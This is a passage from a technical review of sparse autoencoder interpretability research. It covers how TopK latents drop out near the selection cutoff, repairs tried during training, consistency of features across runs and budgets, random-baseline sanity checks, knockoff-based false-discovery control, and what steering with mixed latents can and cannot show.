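A latent's *margin* is how far its score can fall, with all other scores fixed, before it stops being active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives a formula that covers both cases. If pⱼ is the score of an active latent j and θₖ₊₁ is the highest score that the SAE doesn't select, the margin is

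$$\mu_j = p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\,0).$$

Latent C has a margin of 0.02 on text 1 and 0.03 on text 2. Huang and colleagues measure only a latent's distance to the cutoff between selected and rejected latents. For latent C on text 2, that distance is 0.13, which overstates its margin.

Li measured how easily the set of active latents changes in public TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models. These SAEs select 16 or 32 of 32,768 latents. Setting one active latent to zero in one layer changed which latents were active in the next layer's SAE in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's value by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases. These were direct interventions, so the results don't measure how often a paraphrase would have the same effect.

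When a latent drops out, the change in the network can also look larger than it is. Li converted the latents that became active or inactive back into a change in the activation vector. The result was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change, and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancelled the excess. In the TopK SAEs, latents that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activation values, compared with 5% in an SAE with a plain ReLU. A ReLU latent decreases gradually to zero, whereas a TopK latent can drop to zero straight from the cutoff value.

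### Whether crowding at the cutoff explains the loss

Huang and colleagues attribute this to a larger k putting the cutoff where many latents have similar scores. They call an input near-cutoff if the lowest selected score and the highest rejected score differ by less than 0.01. The share of such inputs rose from 10% at k = 32 to 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, but hardly changed with dictionary size.

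The margins of individual latents also predicted dropouts. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers (guessing gives 0.5). When Huang and colleagues divided the latents into eight groups by margin, 94.1% of those in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

These two results can't come from the same set of cases, because the dropout rates in the eight groups imply an AUROC of about 0.90. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs in the full collection, so they seem to include every selected latent, even those with negative scores, which were never active.

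The ranks also suggest that many of these dropouts were not caused by competition. In the fourth group, 68% of latents dropped out, yet their average rank on the paraphrase was 99, well inside the top 128. Many probably stayed in the top 128 but scored zero or less.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many dropouts had each cause, but they mention that the last selected score is often negative at larger budgets. On those inputs, it doesn't matter if many scores are close to the cutoff, because two latents with negative scores can swap places without changing which latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that selected scores are almost always positive at reasonable budgets, so the negative scores may come from the averaged inputs.

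Crowding does not predict sensitivity in other comparisons either. As training increased from 200,000 to 10 million tokens, the share of inputs near the cutoff fell from 66.5% to 54.0%, but sensitivity also fell.

A gap of 0.01 may be too small to matter. In a sample of 49 rare latents that dropped out of the selection, the median distance to the cutoff was 0.285. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) found a median gap of only 0.0001 in an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 256. The smallest noise they tested was at least 80 times the gap. When scores shift by that much, doubling or halving the gap makes little difference. A latent's distance to the cutoff is a better guide to whether it will drop out.

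### Thresholds instead of a cutoff

In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent's margin is its score minus its own threshold, so other latents' scores don't affect whether it stays active. Huang and colleagues tested 9,174 active latents in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B. When the input was paraphrased, 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds became inactive, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Latents with small margins are therefore more likely to drop out even when latents don't compete to be active. Because the test covered only one SAE, it can't show whether a larger L0 makes dropouts more common.

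Baker and Li's experiments suggest that thresholds make the selection of latents more repeatable. They added random noise to the scores during training, then encoded the same token twice with different noise. They divided the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once. At the lowest noise level, the result was 0.29 for TopK, 0.21 for BatchTopK and 0.71 for JumpReLU. Chance would give about 0.07.

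These SAEs were trained on a one-layer language model, and they could adapt to the noise during training. Random noise also changes each score independently, whereas a paraphrase changes the scores of related latents together. The three methods could therefore rank differently for paraphrases.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a repair called pairwise rank stabilization. During training, the SAE also receives pairs of averaged vectors, one from a text x and one from its paraphrase x′. The repair adds a penalty when a latent that was active on x scores too low on x′:

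$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{i\ \text{active on}\ x}\,\max\!\big(0,\ \gamma - [\,a_i(x') - B(x')\,]\big).$$

Here aᵢ(x′) is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The target γ is 0.01, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If B is 0.40, a latent with a score of 0.30 adds 0.11 to the penalty before weighting, while one with a score of 0.45 adds nothing. A latent can avoid the penalty without getting back into the top k, because B is slightly below the cutoff.

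The table compares this repair with two alternatives on the validation set, for SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 128:

| Added training goal | Rare-feature sensitivity | Near-cutoff inputs | Squared error | Latents ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Same active latents on both texts | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Wider gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
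| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Directly widening the gap halved the share of inputs near the cutoff, but it quadrupled the error and made features less reliable. Rank stabilization gave the largest gain without reducing that share.

Huang and colleagues chose the settings for rank stabilization from 16 combinations on the validation set, so the held-out result is the fairer measure. On the held-out data, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, but rare features still dropped out about 45% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested only the unmodified SAE and rank stabilization on this data, so the advantage of rank stabilization over the simpler goal of matching active latents is unconfirmed.

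The cost in reconstruction is small, but most of the gain may not be specific to meaning. In a separate measurement, Huang and colleagues also checked whether latents active on one text were active on a paraphrase of a different text:

| | Own paraphrase | Unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| Rank stabilization | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

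The repair made rare latents more likely to stay active on the right paraphrase, but it increased their chance of being active on the wrong one by almost as much. It may have raised the scores of many selected latents from below zero to above zero, regardless of the text. The high rates on unrelated text also show that sensitivity needs a baseline, since a latent that is always active has a perfect sensitivity of 1.

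On Qwen, the repair raised sensitivity by 1.7 points. On Gemma, it lowered sensitivity by 0.8 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

### Features that should respond to wording

A feature that responds to particular words should become inactive when a paraphrase replaces them. Gerasimov and colleagues found features that respond to words starting with "Tro", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some infrequent features track words or syntax that a paraphrase changes.

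In one example from Huang and colleagues, the paraphrase of a sentence about the pop group BIGBANG replaces "transcends" with "surpasses", and a latent falls from rank 128 to rank 155. This drop is correct if the latent represents the word "transcends", but a failure if it represents popular music. They don't describe what their latents respond to, so the share of real failures is unknown.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

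Huang and colleagues took the idea of sensitivity from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025). For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages with the traits those had in common, instead of paraphrasing them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. A feature that tracks a word can score well, because if every example contains "watermelon", the new passages should too.

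Human raters found 79% of the new passages that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be real gaps in the features. Some features that look easy to interpret also have these gaps. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

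In JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity rose with L0 at a fixed dictionary size. A noisier comparison of seven kinds of SAE, including TopK, showed the same general trend. This fits the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased. Tian and colleagues' test detects missed occurrences but not false activations.

Absorption could also contribute. *A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes it to sparsity pressure, because the autoencoder uses one fewer latent when the general one stays inactive. A larger budget reduces this pressure, so general features should activate more reliably.

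The two studies also count different activations. Tian and colleagues use 15 examples per feature, 10 of which are its strongest activations. Huang and colleagues count every activation, and raising k from 32 to 128 adds weaker ones, ranked 33rd to 128th. Suppose latents in the top 32 stay active 80% of the time at either budget, and the weaker ones 45%. Sensitivity would then fall from 0.80 at k = 32 to 0.54 at k = 128 solely because the weaker activations were included.

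Strong activations could even become more reliable as k grows. In the example with text 1, latent C drops out at k = 3 but stays active at k = 4. The same SAEs could therefore show rising sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' test and falling sensitivity in Huang and colleagues' test as k grows. Huang and colleagues don't track a fixed set of strong activations across budgets, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 14.8-point drop comes from the added weak activations.

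The disagreement about dictionary size may be smaller than it looks. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. They excluded 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the larger ones, mostly because the features were too infrequent or weren't active on shortened passages. Huang and colleagues' main comparison stopped at 12,288 latents, but sensitivity also fell in their Gemma check, where the dictionary grew to 65,536.

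## What can be claimed about a feature that depends on the budget

Suppose an SAE trained at k = 32 has a latent that is active on French poems, and an SAE trained at k = 64 has no similar latent. A researcher can still say that the first SAE's latent detects French poetry. The claim that the language model itself uses "French poetry" as a unit is much stronger, and researchers disagree about whether SAEs can support it.

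Paulo and Belrose advise against the stronger claim. Since their two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, they regard learned features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features so they can check, for instance, that the model will never lie, which would require the complete list.

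### Unique, complete and atomic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it is the only such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its units splits into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity with SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. L0 was between 35 and 44 in all of them, so the results are about changes in dictionary size at an almost constant budget.

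*SAE stitching* tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably already had a similar latent, so the combined SAE adds the same content twice. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well, so a latent was classed as novel if its similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

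By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.77 higher than the larger SAE's, and on other inputs it was 0.48 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to miss some content altogether.

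Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

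Leask and colleagues attribute latents that represent combinations of features to the pressure for sparsity. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, or nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the six directions are at right angles and have magnitude 1, the six latents leave a squared error of 1 on every input at k = 1, while the nine latents leave no error. At k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. A small budget therefore favours combinations, although this experiment didn't vary the budget.

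The stitching results are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence against atomicity is weaker, because a meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity budget. With eight active latents instead of four, it might split "Einstein" differently. A network could also use "Einstein" as one unit even though its direction overlaps with those of other scientists. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

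Some changes between dictionaries may come from the SAE's objective and have no counterpart in the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no feature is active only when another is. If a network had a feature for poetry and one for sonnets, which are always poems, an optimal SAE couldn't reproduce that pair and would have to split or absorb one of them. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training dataset but violated them more as the data became less similar to it.

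### The case for requiring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers give up too easily on finding the same features in every run. If features change between runs, researchers have to label every new SAE from scratch and can't check an explanation built on features from an earlier run. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want claims about causes or safety to come with a measurement of consistency.

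Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries. It differs from Fel and colleagues' stability score only in that it also counts opposite directions as a match. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The average similarity between paired features was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 when the features' cosine similarity was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was below 0.11.

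The 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of SAE and kept the most consistent one. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The many rarely active latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE lowered its average, which may explain part of the disagreement.

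Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with k latents per input, and in each dictionary no two different codes of that size give the same vector. With enough suitable data, the dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. For m latents, the theorem uses this many inputs:

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2 .$$

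For the synthetic test, with 16 latents and k = 3, the theorem requires 940,800 inputs. The test used 50,000, and TopK still matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. With 16,384 latents and k = 32, the theorem requires about 10²⁰⁰ inputs. It shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it can't account for the results on Pythia.

On synthetic data, Song and colleagues found that PW-MCC, which measures the match between runs, rose and fell with the match to the true features, and that both were lower when k was too small or too large. They suggest using PW-MCC to choose k, and describe it as a practical lower bound on the match to the true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because different runs kept different duplicates.

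This bound can fail. If every seed learns the dictionary with the 17-degree tilt from the earlier two-feature calculation, PW-MCC is 1, while the average match to the true features is 0.98. The gap is small here but grows with the tilt.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much larger failure. In 200 training runs on synthetic data, every SAE reconstructed its inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered the true dictionary. The best cosine similarity with a true feature was typically between 0.5 and 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. Although every run failed in the same way, the runs may not have learned the same directions.

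### Whether one budget is correct

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a network's features have a true L0, and that an SAE with a different L0 learns wrong features. If they are right, some of the variation between budgets is error, and a feature found in one SAE may be missing from another because the second SAE's budget is wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence from language models comes from BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell below about 200, c_dec, their measure of mixing, rose sharply. Sparse probing, which predicts known properties of a text from a few latents, worked best near an L0 of 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too small a budget.

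Even so, one budget may not suit all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that in Gemma's layer 12, some latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. The budget would then be too small for some latents and too large for others. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, did better than BatchTopK at such high L0s.

Setting the correct budget also doesn't guarantee that an SAE learns the correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the same number of latents as features and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK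 recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%.

The features in this test activated independently, so correlations between them can't explain the failure. A more likely cause is crowding, since there were 32 times as many features as dimensions. The 50-feature model that BatchTopK solved exactly had twice as many dimensions as features.

### SAEs with random parts

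Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether common quality measures can tell learned features from random ones. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE fixed at random values. One version had a frozen decoder, so its directions never changed. Another had a frozen encoder, so each latent's scores depended on a random direction. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

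| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test copies latent values from one word to another. After a transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's answers should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In a separate test of how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88.

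Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance. Sparse probing is also a weaker guide to the correct L0, because random directions do nearly as well on a similar test.

However, the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, so training can move every latent a long way towards a useful direction. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the possible perpendicular cosine from 0.6 to 0.31, single-latent probing still scored 0.637 and causal editing 0.681.

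The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also overstates the similarity. Across three models and layers, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. Repeating the probing evaluation on a single SAE changes its score very little, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from training.

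Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes one in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers already knew which information the model uses for this task. When they tried to control its answer by changing a few latents, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

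*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width on tasks that match biomedical terms. The score depends on the rank of the correct match, with 1 for first place and ½ for second. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher. The comparison slightly favours the trained SAE, because 11% of the random features were never active in a sample used to set their threshold.

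Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that latents from such models were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even an untrained model passes on.

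### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A researcher who searches a whole dictionary for latents linked to a concept will find some by luck. If none of 32,768 latents had anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 1,600. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with *knockoffs*, a statistical method.

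For every latent, the method generates a fake one, its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then predicts the label from all the latents and knockoffs together. The score Wⱼ is the size of latent j's weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent that is irrelevant to the label is equally likely to win or lose against its knockoff, so the number of clear losers is an estimate of the number of false winners. The method selects all latents with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

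$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\;\le\; q .$$

The value q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept on average. Enkhbayar set q at 0.1 and tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents. For the formula to hold, at most 11 latents can have scored below their knockoffs by at least the margin required for selection.

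The guarantee depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, but SAE activations are mostly zero. One selected latent was active on only 5% of the reviews. The real share of false discoveries could therefore be higher than 10%.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for film directors would be irrelevant to sentiment and still represent something real. A latent can also fail the test because another latent carries the same information, as might happen when a larger dictionary or budget splits a feature in two.

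Knockoffs can show that most latents on a list predict a label, but not that the model uses those latents, because the test never changes the model's activations. Running the method at several budgets would control false discoveries within each dictionary, but wouldn't show which dictionary is right.

### What mixing would do to steering

If a latent's decoder direction mixes several features, steering with it adds all of them to the model's activations at once. Suppose a model has separate directions f for French, p for poetry and h for Harry Potter, at right angles to each other, and no further direction for French poetry. An SAE with a small budget has learned a single latent for the combination, with a small negative component of Harry Potter:

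$$w = 0.70\,f + 0.70\,p - 0.14\,h .$$

A researcher who labels this latent "French poetry" and steers with a strength of 10 adds 7 units of French and 7 units of poetry, and subtracts 1.4 units of Harry Potter. The model might write French verse on most prompts, so the steering would seem to work. The subtraction might matter only on prompts about wizards, and a negative amount of Harry Potter may not correctly describe any text.

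Many small components can together do more harm than one. If a latent contained 100 unrelated features at −0.05 each, they would make up a quarter of its squared length. At a strength of 10, they would push the activations 5 units in unwanted directions. The latent would still have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the feature it should represent, well above the usual threshold for a match.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this kind of mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results, but they didn't test the idea. One could test it directly by training SAEs with several budgets on the same model, steering with matching latents from each, and checking whether the side effects shrink near the supposed correct L0.

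### Four claims about "French poetry"

There are four claims that a researcher might make about this latent, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| It predicts French poetry in this SAE | Detection and probing scores on new texts that clearly beat SAEs with random parts; knockoffs, if the researcher searched many latents |
| It returns at other budgets and seeds | Matches in SAEs with another k, compared with matches in SAEs retrained at the same k |
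| It affects the model's output | Changes in the text when the researcher adds or removes the latent, compared with the effect of random directions |
| The model itself uses it as a unit | Signs that later layers respond to French poetry as such, and not just to French and to poetry |

In the example, the first three claims are true and the last one is false. To see that the latent predicts French poetry, suppose every feature has magnitude 1 when present and the latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1:

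| Text | Score | Active |
|---|---|---|
| French novel | 0.70 | No |
| English poem | 0.70 | No |
| French translation of Harry Potter | 0.56 | No |
| French poem | 1.40 | Yes |

The latent detects French poems perfectly, although the model has no separate direction for them. The SAE's threshold creates the category by selecting texts that are both French and poetic.

The latent could also reappear with every seed if the small budget favours combining French and poetry. A larger budget might separate the two, but the matching rule might still count either part as a match for the combined latent, because the combined direction has a cosine of 0.70 with each part, right at the usual threshold. Even a perfect match at every budget would only show that SAEs in general tend to learn the combination.

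Steering also can't show which dictionary lists the model's own units, because the model responds only to the total vector it receives. Adding 10w is the same operation as adding 7f, 7p and −1.4h from another dictionary, so the text that follows is the same. Removing the latent's contribution has the same limitation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends checking whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient to produce it, and specific to it. In this example, a specificity test with suitable prompts could reveal the Harry Potter component. But none of these tests could distinguish one unit for French poetry from two units that the researcher always changes together.

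To test whether the model has a unit for French poetry, a researcher could check whether the activations for French poems contain a component that French prose and English poems don't account for, then change only that component and see whether later layers respond. The directions for French and for poetry would have to come from labelled texts or another dictionary. A positive result would still cover only one feature in one layer, not provide a complete list of the model's units.
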